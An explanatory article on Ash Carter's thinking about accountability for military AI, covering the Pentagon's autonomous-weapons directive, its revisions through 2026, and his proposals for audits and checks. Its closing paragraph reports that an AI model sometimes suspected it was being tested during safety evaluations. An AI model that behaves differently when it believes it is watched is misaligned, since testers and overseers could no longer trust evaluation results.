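# Ash Carter on Responsible AI in Defense

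## Carter's career, writings and the 2018 lecture

Ash Carter (1954–2022) was an American physicist who spent most of his career in defense. He served as US Secretary of Defense from February 2015 to January 2017. Earlier, as Deputy Secretary, he signed the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once switched on. After leaving office he went to Harvard, where he wrote and lectured on how governments and technology companies should handle new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that a person must always answer for what a military AI system does, that engineers can design systems to make this possible, and that people who understand the technology should help the Pentagon get it right.

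### From particle physics to the Pentagon

Carter studied physics and medieval history at Yale and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford in 1979. In its obituary, Harvard Kennedy School also lists research posts at Rockefeller University, MIT and the Brookhaven and Fermilab laboratories. He moved into defense partly by chance. In remarks that the Department of Defense published, Carter recalled that when he was about 25, he heard William Perry, then the Pentagon's under secretary for technology, speak at a physics conference about how technical thinking could serve national security. Carter had no background in the field and went, he said, "on a lark". Perry became his mentor and later Secretary of Defense.

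The Department of Defense's official biography, *Ashton B. Carter*, dates his government service from 1981, when he became an analyst in the Secretary's office. He was an assistant secretary from 1993 to 1996, under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics (in effect the chief weapons buyer) from 2009 to 2011, and deputy secretary from October 2011 to December 2013. Between these posts he taught at Harvard.

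At Harvard, Carter did the kind of work he later urged on others. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former U.S. Defense Secretary Ash Carter Remembered as 'Laser Smart'* (2022), he became director of the Kennedy School's Center for Science and International Affairs in 1990. After the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, he formed a working group on how to keep control of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. He wrote up the answer with a colleague, Steven Miller, and then persuaded Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to sponsor legislation based on it. From 1993 he ran the resulting program at the Pentagon, and it removed nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

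In 2017 Carter returned to lead the same center, by then called the Belfer Center, succeeding Graham Allison, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* (2017). There he set up the Technology and Public Purpose Project. According to the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose*, the project held that technology will inevitably advance but will not inevitably bring progress for everyone, and that solutions need both government regulation and industry self-governance. Carter died on 24 October 2022. The Belfer Center's *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023) describes a summit the project held in his memory the following May. The center now writes of the project in the past tense.

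### The main writings

Five texts carry most of Carter's thinking on technology and responsibility. Only the lecture began as a Belfer Center publication.

- November 2017: *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, an essay in *MIT Technology Review* on the atomic scientists as a model.
- August 2018: *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, a lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, which the Belfer Center issued as a report.
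- November 2018: *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose*, a short article adapted from the lecture, which ran in *The Atlantic*.
- June 2019: *Inside the Five-Sided Box*, a memoir about running the Pentagon, from the publisher Dutton.
- Spring 2022: *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

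Of the five, only the *Daedalus* essay is entirely about AI. The memoir covers budgets, Congress, war plans and personnel, with one chapter on being a scientist in the Pentagon. Carter also put his name to *America Must Shape the World's AI Norms*, a joint article in *Defense One* with three other former secretaries of defense. In it, Carter, Cohen and colleagues (2020) warned that authoritarian governments would build their own values into AI if the United States did not lead.

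### The atomic scientists as a model

Carter's elders in particle physics had worked on the Manhattan Project or entered the field just after it. In the lecture, he names Sidney Drell, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin as his mentors. In 2017, Carter described that generation as proud of the atomic bomb, which had ended one world war and, they believed, prevented another. They also knew its dangers at first hand, so they worked in parallel on reconnaissance satellites to check whether countries were keeping arms agreements, and on containment vessels to hold in radioactive leaks from reactors.

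He took from them the belief that people who can build a technology that changes the world have a duty to help control the results. He also argued, on practical grounds, that if technologists stay away, politicians and judges will make the choices anyway, many of them without understanding the technology.

The history is less harmonious than Carter makes it sound, as his own part in it shows. In 1984 he wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from orbit, popularly called Star Wars. Carter later said he had done such an evaluation "for the Pentagon" and had concluded that the idea would not work. The preface to the 1984 paper names a different client, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The Pentagon formally asked that office to withdraw the paper, alleging "numerous errors", according to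 the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, which is itself critical of the office. In October 1984 two of his mentors went further. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, published in *Scientific American*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) wrote that the program was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would set off a major expansion of the arms race.

Carter says that the scientists came "from various ideological and political directions", but when he presents them as an example to younger engineers, he stresses the ones who joined in and found solutions. Bethe and Garwin also used their expertise to tell the public that a military program was a mistake. An engineer who objects to a Pentagon project after studying it closely can therefore also claim to follow their example.

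### The argument of the 2018 lecture

The nonpartisan Aspen Strategy Group brings together current and former officials, scholars and executives every summer. Carter, a member, had pressed its leaders to make technology the theme for 2018, and he gave that year's Ernest May lecture, named after the Harvard historian who wrote about how policymakers use history. Carter agreed with May that leaders in office reason mostly from precedent and seldom from science or economics, so he built the lecture on precedent.

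Carter begins with technical progress, which he thinks nobody can stop. In his view, the laws of nature set its general direction, but which technologies grow fastest depends on the mission that "motivates and rewards the innovators", such as health, advertising, cheap energy, education or national defense. He rejects the idea that progress follows a logic of its own. The rest of his argument rests on the premise that rewards steer invention, so a society can change what its engineers build by changing the rewards.

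When Carter was young, most important technology came from America, and most of that came from the government or from work it sponsored. By 2018 technology was commercial and global, so the U.S. government could no longer set its purposes alone, and some of the moral guidance would have to come from companies and the people in them. For this reason Carter spoke of "public purpose" rather than "public policy", which he thought suggested only government action.

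Carter said the Pentagon still spent some $80 billion a year on research and development, more than twice as much as Google, Microsoft and Apple combined. The lecture also opens *Technology and National Security*, a book from the same meeting edited by Bitounis and Price (2019). The book's introduction gives a much smaller figure for science and technology research, less than 1 percent of a defense budget of nearly $716 billion, or about $7 billion at most. Presumably the larger sum includes the development of particular weapons, which would explain how the Pentagon could outspend the companies and still depend on them for new ideas.

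Carter doubted that the companies were ready for the role. He argued that the culture of digital technology grew out of the counterculture and combined distrust of government with an assumption that the public good would emerge on its own. He had more hope for the students he met at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, who wanted to do something more important than "get people to click on ads".

Carter answers the belief that progress is automatic with the example of the move from farm to factory. Hundreds of millions of people changed their way of life, and most ended up much better off. But the change took decades and brought urban ghettos and the rise of communism, and in some countries, Russia above all, it failed. Where it succeeded, Carter says, people had built institutions alongside the factories. His examples include limits on child labor, compulsory schooling, public health boards, labor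 unions, reporters who exposed abuses, the regulation of food and medicine, and the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890.

On food and medicine, Carter explains that villagers knew who had made what they ate, but city dwellers buying factory goods could not find out, so mass production became acceptable only once somebody enforced minimum standards. In 2022 he added that schools prepared a farm population for industrial jobs, labor reforms made large corporations tolerable to their workers, and food and drug standards let Americans trust products from the other side of the continent.

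Carter then turns to the disruptions of his own day, in three groups: digital technology, biotechnology, and jobs and training. AI is one of two digital topics and takes up about a tenth of the text. Social media gets more than twice as much space, and he makes many proposals about it. He thought Congress had wasted its 2018 hearings with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, partly because members no longer had the Office of Technology Assessment to brief them. He wanted a mix of self-regulation and informed regulation, drawing on antitrust law. He also imagined competing channels that would each choose content with a different algorithm. Users could switch among them, and a public commission would write some rules for all of them.

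Carter warned that cheap laboratory services and venture capital would bring people into biotechnology who had never absorbed the norms that come with federal research funding and drug approval. The situation reminded him of the early internet. On jobs, he asked the young engineers working on the driverless car about "the carless driver."

The Belfer Center's *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good* discusses AI briefly. In it, Carter recalls the 2012 directive, tells designers they must make their systems' decisions traceable so that people can account for errors, and addresses the Google employees who had refused to work on military AI.

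### How far the factory analogy reaches

Carter has good historical grounds for his negative claim, since markets and machines did not produce food safety or schooling by themselves. Anyone who expects AI's problems to resolve themselves has to explain why AI should be different. The point about anonymous goods also applies well to AI. A patient or a driver cannot inspect the AI system that affects her, just as a city dweller could not inspect a cannery, so it is reasonable to look for someone who can inspect it for her.

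Carter's historical account is a weaker guide to what should be done. His list mixes laws, schools, newspapers and unions, which worked in different ways, and he does not say which of them mattered most or what Russia lacked. A reader could accept the whole account and still not know whether AI needs licensing, strict liability, compulsory audits or an outright ban on some uses. Carter himself points out that the old reforms took decades, and he was not sure that the present pace of change would allow as much time.

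The lecture credits the reforms to the American Progressives and the British Chartists, while the *Atlantic* article mentions only the Progressives. The Chartists campaigned mainly for the vote, so they are an odd group to credit with rules on food and medicine. In either case, the pressure came largely from outside industry, from workers, reporters and reformers, and factory owners often resisted it. Carter's atomic scientists, by contrast, restrained their own invention. He uses both stories to argue that technologists should work with government, but the factory story fits at least as well with the view that outsiders must force the builders to act.

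The analogy is even looser for weapons. Factory reforms protected people who could vote, strike or buy from someone else. A foreign civilian killed in a mistaken airstrike could do none of these things, and the government that would write the rules also uses the weapon. Carter does not solve this problem in his passage on AI. He proposes no new agency or statute, and relies instead on a Pentagon directive, on judges who will reject excuses, and on customers who will not adopt a system that nobody can explain.

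### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

Debate about that directive turns on a few terms, and people often use them loosely.

An *autonomous weapon system* can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. For example, a crew might launch a drone to attack radars along a stretch of coast they have chosen. The drone circles and searches for radar signals, and its software chooses which radar to dive at.

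A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that a human operator has selected. For example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it. A camera or radar in the missile's nose then feeds data to an onboard computer, which steers the missile. Carter cited missiles of this kind as evidence that autonomy in warfare is nothing new. He was right in the everyday sense of autonomy, since the missile flies itself, but under the definitions given here it is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target.

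*Human in the loop* means that a person must approve each use of force before it happens. An air-defense battery may detect an incoming rocket, calculate an interception and then wait for an operator to press the button. If the crew switches the same battery to automatic fire, no human is in the loop, even if someone is watching the screen and can shut the battery off. The phrase describes how people operate a weapon, and the hardware can be identical in both cases.

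The 2012 directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", though many people think American policy requires one. Carter later called such a rule "utterly infeasible".

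## The 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and Carter's accounts of it

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), directive number 3000.09, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. Nor does it define "appropriate" or specify when someone must exercise this judgment, so an officer's decision to send a weapon into an area might be enough, as might an operator's decision to fire at one particular tank. A separate clause requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

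The directive supports this standard with more specific requirements. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or get further input from an operator. Its makers must minimize failures that could cause it to hit unintended targets or let outsiders take control of it. If the makers later change the software, testers must confirm that the safety features still work and look for new behavior.

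The controls must make sense to a trained operator, give traceable feedback on the weapon's status, and include clear steps for switching functions on and off. Even with this feedback, an operator may know that a weapon is searching without knowing why it picked one truck over another.

Three classes of weapon can then go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process, with no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, using any kind of force. If one is mounted on an unmanned vehicle that loses its radio link, it must not pick new targets by itself.
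- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, when they defend a manned base or vehicle against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

Three officials must approve everything else twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 these were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition (Carter's own job until 2011) and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look at the design, test plans and a preliminary legal review the first time, and at test results, training and a completed legal review the second time. If the military need is urgent, they may ask the deputy secretary, who was Carter when the directive took effect, to waive any of these requirements except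 the legal review.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and it does not cover systems for cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance.

### Three weapons under the directive

A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive, so it needs no senior review. Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The pilot fires toward the spot where the enemy should be, and the seeker locks on to what it detects there. The directive classes these as semi-autonomous too, provided that the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as on what it can do.

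The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it automatically, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It does not need senior review, however, because an operator supervises it, the ship has a crew to protect, and the gun fires at missiles. The same gun guarding an unmanned ship would have needed review under the 2012 directive.

Suppose a company offers a drone that searches a valley and attacks anyone its software classifies as an enemy fighter. No operator selects the individual, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. It uses lethal force and defends no base or vehicle, so neither of the other exemptions applies. The three officials must review it, and if they are satisfied on every point, the Pentagon may build and field it. The restriction on selecting humans appears only in the exemption for defensive systems, where it helps determine which weapons need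 a review. No clause forbids human targets outright. The officials could still refuse the drone. Lawyers might also find that it cannot tell fighters from civilians, in which case the law of war would prohibit it whatever the directive permits.

### Carter's descriptions, 2016 to 2022

Carter publicly described the American position at least six times after he became Secretary of Defense, and someone who heard only one of these accounts could badly misunderstand the directive.

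In 2016, on a flight back to Washington, Carter told reporters that in the application of force "there will never be true autonomy", because human beings would be involved. (Breaking Defense's article on the remarks, *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says*, has the words "in the loop" in brackets, so the reporters probably supplied them.) The directive does not use the term "true autonomy", and it allows weapons that meet its own definition of autonomous. In explaining what he meant, Carter himself talked about sending "an autonomous system" to use force. He said that whether you send such a system, a subordinate command or a manned aircraft, you want it to use the information on site, but you give orders beforehand so that everything it does complies with the law and with American doctrine.

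He added that autonomous decision-making would come first in areas such as cyber defense and electronic warfare. This fits the directive, which does not cover cyber systems and exempts some jamming from senior review.

In his 2018 Aspen lecture, where he also misdated the directive, Carter said the rule required a human to make every decision in systems "executing or assisting" lethal force. This is the strictest of his accounts and the furthest from the text. A Phalanx gun on automatic fire, for example, shoots without a person making each decision. "Assisting" is also too broad, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers a weapon's own software for suggesting targets, but not a separate program that sorts intelligence for analysts, even if that program's recommendations lead to someone's death.

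In GZERO Media's clip *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, probably from 2019, Carter said that the way the directive reads, "there will not be weapons that are autonomous". The directive does not rule them out. It defines autonomous weapons, allows some without senior review and sets out how officials can approve the rest. His next sentence, that a human being would always be involved in decision making, is easier to defend.

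Carter gave a more careful account before the 2020 election, at an event that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of AI, Ethics, and Defense*. He said that the United States would not have "totally autonomous lethal weapons" and that a human being had to be involved "at some stage". He acknowledged that the person could not be like a chip in a circuit diagram, and said that "man in the loop" was the wrong picture for what he called a different kind of responsibility. "At some stage" is loose enough to fit the directive, since the stage could be mission planning.

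In 2021 Carter said that having a person in the loop was not practical. A year later, in the *Daedalus* essay, he called the formulation "technically ignorant" because the whole point of such machines is to work faster and more accurately than people, often without any contact with them. Yet the essay begins with the answer he gave as secretary when asked whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons. He had said no, because the department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force.

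### Can one reading reconcile them?

The comparison with a subordinate is the most promising way to reconcile these statements. An officer who sends out a patrol decides where it goes, what it is for and what it must not do. The patrol then chooses whom to shoot at, but is still considered to be under human direction. If Carter meant by "true autonomy" a weapon that fights without any such orders, then "never" is consistent with the directive, with "at some stage" and with his scorn for the idea of a man in the loop.

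This reading rules out almost nothing. It would allow the drone in the valley, as long as an officer had set the valley, the hours and the kind of person to attack. Most people who heard the Secretary of Defense say "never" about killer robots would have thought he was ruling out that drone. The reading also does not make the 2018 account accurate, since a commander who sets limits in advance does not make every decision. It makes the 2019 account accurate only if "autonomous" means something different there than in the directive Carter was citing.

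In 2016 two of the three reviewing officials worked for Carter, so he could promise that nothing like the drone would get through while he was in charge, whatever the directive allowed. That promise seems to have matched practice, since a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. But such a promise lasts only while the person who made it holds office. In 2018 and 2019 Carter was out of office and describing the directive itself, and on those two occasions his assurances clearly went further than the rule.

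The comparison also has a weakness, because a drone, unlike a soldier, cannot understand what an order is for, refuse it if it is unlawful, or go to prison for what it does. Responsibility that soldiers and officers share in an ordinary unit would therefore fall on the officer alone, who knows the machine mainly through its test results. Carter would probably have accepted this, since by his own account he thought of the directive while imagining a press conference at which he blamed a machine for the deaths of bystanders.

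Others got the directive wrong too. In 2021 a colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons for the Pentagon said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. The think tank CSIS wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that he was "simply wrong." Carter did not cause all of this confusion, but he had signed the directive, and he probably added to the confusion by saying that "there will not be weapons that are autonomous".

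### The dispute over "appropriate levels"

In *US killer robot policy*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2013, Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for limits on military robots, argued that the directive was a green light for autonomous weapons, though most readers had taken it for a restraint. Navy and Pentagon lawyers had objected to such weapons at a 2003 meeting because they assumed that robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants. The Defense Science Board, in a 2012 report that Carter himself had commissioned, complained of obstacles inside the department to the "broad acceptance of autonomy". Gubrud thought the directive overrode this resistance and signaled to manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious about buying autonomous weapons.

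Gubrud objected that "appropriate" in the directive's central standard could mean very little. The judgment might consist of sending a robot on a mission and letting it select the targets. He also thought the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons could not be maintained. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, and the directive does not specify what the operator must do to "select" one, such as whether a spoken OK or a gesture would count. Such a weapon needs at most a trivial modification to work without an operator. Gubrud expected people to blame technical failures when these weapons caused unintended atrocities. If Gubrud is right, the directive would produce the excuse that Carter meant it to prevent.

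Human Rights Watch at first viewed the directive more favorably. Its April 2013 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers, and credited it with requiring a human "in the loop" for lethal force. When Gubrud asked about the supposed moratorium, a Defense Department spokesman told him that the directive was "not a moratorium on anything" and that its ten-year expiry date was routine. The text supports Gubrud, since it requires the three officials' approval for such weapons but contains no default ban for them to lift.

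The two critics agreed that the standard was vague. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would be exercising an appropriate level of judgment, and the directive contains no answer. The group also doubted that any test could reproduce a real enemy who changes his behavior, and pointed out that the directive did not cover the CIA, which ran its own drone strikes.

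There is still a good case for a flexible standard, and the United States made it in an August 2018 paper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which quotes the paper, no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and the right level can differ even between functions of a single weapon. For example, a crew using the Phalanx gun against twenty missiles at once cannot approve each shot separately. A rule that made them try would endanger the ship and might turn approval into a reflex. The crew's judgment is worth more earlier, when someone decides whether to switch to automatic fire and in which direction. Testing, understandable controls and legal review also limit what designers can get away with under this standard.

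This argument is convincing for letting the level of human judgment vary, but much weaker for having no minimum. The directive could have kept its flexibility for guns that shoot down missiles while requiring that a person choose every human target. It could at least have given examples of weapons that would fail its standard. The department that wants the weapon also decides what level is appropriate, and it seldom discloses its decisions. In January 2023, an unnamed official told campaigners that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch.

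### The 2023 reissue

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed a new version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who led the work, called it "not a major policy change". According to Breaking Defense (2023), he also said that the directive only set requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The definition of an autonomous weapon and the standard of appropriate judgment are almost unchanged. The drone in the valley would still need two reviews and could pass them.

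The reissue loosened some rules. It added a fourth class of weapons exempt from senior review, supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against attack by equipment such as drones, so a Phalanx gun on an unmanned ship no longer needs that review. The waiver clause no longer exempts the legal review from waiver, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of every such weapon.

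Other changes at least partly answered critics. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes is now reviewed as autonomous, which partly addresses Gubrud's worry about weapons that are easy to convert. A "specific target group" now means something like one particular formation of tanks, so an operator cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous by selecting all tanks of a given model. Approved weapons need a new review after substantial changes to their algorithms, missions or targets. The reissue also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI and requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Even under the new wording, some weapons that can act autonomously are still in service as semi-autonomous ones, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

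Human Rights Watch, which had become more critical, objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control" and that tests now had to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons worked properly, rather than "ensure" it. It also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out indirect harm to civilians. That fear looks overstated, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

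### The revision ordered in 2026

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described U.S. policy as not banning lethal autonomous weapons. Under the policy, human judgment meant broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and did not require manual control. Officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

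By then Congress had begun to monitor the policy through three annual defense laws, but it had not written its own standard. The law for 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain why. The law for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law for 2026 also requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

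On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the letter, Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks how a hurried revision would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also asks about AI programs that recommend targets, the "assisting" systems that Carter had claimed in 2018 were covered by the directive. He warns that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that would lead an ally to close its bases to American forces.

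The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the senior review has been kept. Meanwhile, on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's drone programs under one four-star headquarters. He chose Owen West to lead the project, and West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the office Carter founded in Silicon Valley. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo reported in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and his deputy plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, but they wrote that if no legislation follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

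## Carter's engineering approach to accountability for AI errors

Carter worked out his view of AI errors by imagining a press conference after an American airstrike has killed bystanders. Reporters ask who is responsible, and the Secretary of Defense replies that it is tragic but the machine did it. Carter begins his 2022 *Daedalus* essay with this scene and calls the reply unacceptable and immoral. In the 2018 lecture, which the Belfer Center published, he said he would be "crucified" for it. He expected the same for the designer of a driverless car if it killed an old man and the designer could not explain what happened, because judges would accept only an account of human responsibility.

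In the essay, Carter asks what could justify the risk of a terrible error and answers that in one sense nothing can. But people are going to use AI anyway, so rather than rule out fielding fallible systems, he looks for what can limit the moral error, including "diligent, genuine, and documented efforts" to avoid tragedies. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2020, he added that a judge, a jury or reporters at a press conference would accept a reasonable explanation if a reasonable person would say the department had made a reasonable effort. He did not think this would let a Secretary "completely get off the hook".

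This is close to the way courts treat medical negligence. A surgeon is liable for a patient's death only if the care fell short of what the profession expects. The builders of military AI have had much less time than surgeons to settle on such a standard. In most of the essay, Carter tries to say what reasonable care would consist of. He adds that such care does not excuse using AI for an inherently immoral purpose, and that deploying AI without such care is indefensible.

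### Algorithms, data and applications

Carter divides an AI system into its algorithm, its data and its application, and proposes checks for each.

Carter wants ethics to be a design requirement for algorithms from the start. He admits this may take "substantial new conceptual invention", and he gives no example of an algorithm with an ethical rule built in. He is more specific about how to motivate engineers. In his experience, specialists who said something couldn't be done usually managed it once the buyer made it a condition of purchase or gave it weight in choosing between bidders. The Pentagon might, for instance, reject any targeting software that doesn't warn users when its pictures of a site are old. Carter also wants the government to fund basic research, because he expects companies to underinvest "until some terrible wrong occurs."

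Carter also says that several equally qualified reviewers should examine the algorithm's design. Vendors will not want to reveal their methods to competitors, so he proposes industry-wide standards and a government role in certifying that products meet them. Regulators already handle rival companies' secrets, and drug makers have to show that a vaccine is safe and effective before release. A second AI program can help with testing by feeding the first an enormous number of inputs and searching the outputs for oddities, which may expose a defect even if nobody can follow the calculations. It might show a classifier the same truck from thousands of angles and list those at which the classifier labels it a tank.

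The data audit starts with where the data came from. The person who originally labeled each picture may have been wrong. Auditors should ask whether the data are biased, outdated, or missing some kinds of cases, such as members of a minority. They should examine the training data, the data the system works on in use, and how well the two match. Carter would let people take hints from bad data but not use the data for "determinations in sensitive applications". This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a hint becomes a determination when the person receiving it has no time to check it.

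The amount of this work needed depends on the application. An advertiser who shows an ad to the wrong person loses very little. Errors in commerce and finance mostly cost money, and firms can allow for them in their prices. Carter applies the strictest scrutiny to the use of force, along with policing, health care, self-driving vehicles and decisions about credit, housing and jobs.

In a January 2021 interview with *WIRED*, Carter used a scale of delegated decisions that ran from launching nuclear weapons, through shooting down an airliner, to firing an interceptor. These decisions differ in how much harm a mistake would do and how long people have to prevent it. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch. An interceptor fired at a false alarm may waste only a missile, while a crew that waits to be certain may lose its ship. These differences support delegating some interceptions to a machine, but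 not the other two decisions.

### Checks borrowed from nuclear weapons and airliners

Carter's main model for good process is the "two-man rule" for nuclear weapons. Anyone who repairs, moves or even touches a bomb must do so with a second person qualified in the same specialty. Even Carter, as Secretary of Defense, was not allowed to be alone with one. The bombs also carry coded locks, so both the people and the hardware would have to fail before someone could misuse a weapon. When Carter ran the program to secure the former Soviet arsenals, he was "in awe" of how such measures protected the weapons while the society around them fell apart.

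Two checkers are much better than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one faulty target in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault about once in a hundred, but if both rely on the same outdated file, the rate may stay close to one in ten. The same problem would affect an AI checker that learned from the same data as the system it is checking. Carter asks for checkers with equal training, but it might have helped to ask for different sources of information too.

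Carter's example of failed checks is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes. He identifies one lapse in design and one in review. Boeing had abandoned the established rule that such software should take its readings from two sensors, and the Federal Aviation Administration had apparently not had experts examine the changes from the older 737 thoroughly enough.

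In 2020, Carter had drawn a different lesson from the same aircraft, the 737. He told the Council that its software was very complicated, yet "you can go back and figure out what went wrong." He conceded that the software wasn't AI. Programmers wrote it as explicit instructions, which an investigator can read. A system that learns from examples may contain no readable rule that explains why it mistook a school for a barracks.

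### From transparency to process

In 2018 Carter had little patience with engineers who told him that their systems did not allow anyone to trace how an algorithm reached a recommendation. He replied that he had heard such excuses for almost four decades about features that designers had not bothered to include, and that if the engineers wanted customers, they "had better make it transparently accountable." In January 2019, according to the Belfer Center's *Responsible AI*, he still called for transparency as a design criterion, so that people could explain AI in human and ethical terms.

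By 2020 Carter had moved somewhat closer to the engineers' position, saying that it was often very hard to work out how an algorithm had made an inference. He still thought that customers should refuse black boxes and demand "some level of transparency". He advised companies to ask the vendor about the algorithm and the data, and whether competing teams had tested the system.

In his 2022 essay, Carter calls literal transparency "completely impractical" because an AI system combines enormous numbers of tiny calculations that people usually cannot separate. He does not mention that he had once dismissed engineers for telling him much the same thing. He still uses his old retort to people who say "it can't be done", but now to demand ethical design in general.

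The change makes his position more realistic, but it means the Secretary can explain less at the press conference. He could say why a traceable system had chosen that building, whereas a well-documented process only lets him say who tested the system, on what data, and what they found. That record of what people did may be enough to show negligence, but the families may still not learn why the building was hit, and the engineers may not learn what to repair.

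Even when nobody can trace an AI system's calculation, the system can record the data it received, its software version, its recommendation and what the operator did next. Investigators could then replay the case, changing one input at a time, to recover part of the missing explanation. Carter's essay does not require such records, though they would fit well with his demand for documentation.

### Blame among many hands

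A careful process may protect everyone from blame. The programmers met the specification, the auditors completed their checklist, the commander used a certified product, and the Secretary has the paperwork. Carter gives this worry some support when he writes that good process controls can reduce the "liability assigned to innovators". He also thinks it unreasonable to blame the final vendor or the user unless someone can show negligence, because many engineers in many places have worked on the software over many years.

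Carter replied in 2020 that if the department killed women and children while he was Secretary, he would feel responsible regardless of what the machine had done. That is to his credit, but feeling responsible doesn't necessarily lead to any consequences. A better reply would separate punishment from the duty to answer for the error. A commander who took every reasonable precaution may deserve no punishment but still have a duty to explain the error to the public, compensate the families and correct the fault. The Pentagon could also assign each check to a named official, who would have to defend it afterward. Under such a rule, a vendor would answer for concealing a known defect, and an official who bought a system whose workings the vendor kept secret could not use that secrecy as an excuse.

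Carter's approach is compatible with this, but his essay does not require it. He explains in some detail how an organization can show that it took care, but says much less about who within it must be held accountable when it did not.

### What testing can miss

Carter accepts that no technology is perfect and asks for accountability that is "good enough" for the purpose. In war, that standard is hard to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error, under conditions that resemble actual use. Even with one error per 1,000 uses, a campaign of 13,500 strikes could include 13 or 14 mistakes.

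Real conditions often differ from the test. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven, the military's AI targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures predate the present software, but they show why one average score can mislead a commander. An enemy will also try to create the conditions in which the system performs poorly.

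A further difficulty is that some AI models can suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety evaluations that it thought it was being tested. Such a remark makes good behavior in the test weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model would behave worse. Carter's "checking AI" judges a system by its outputs over many runs, so it depends on the system behaving much the same in tests as in real use.

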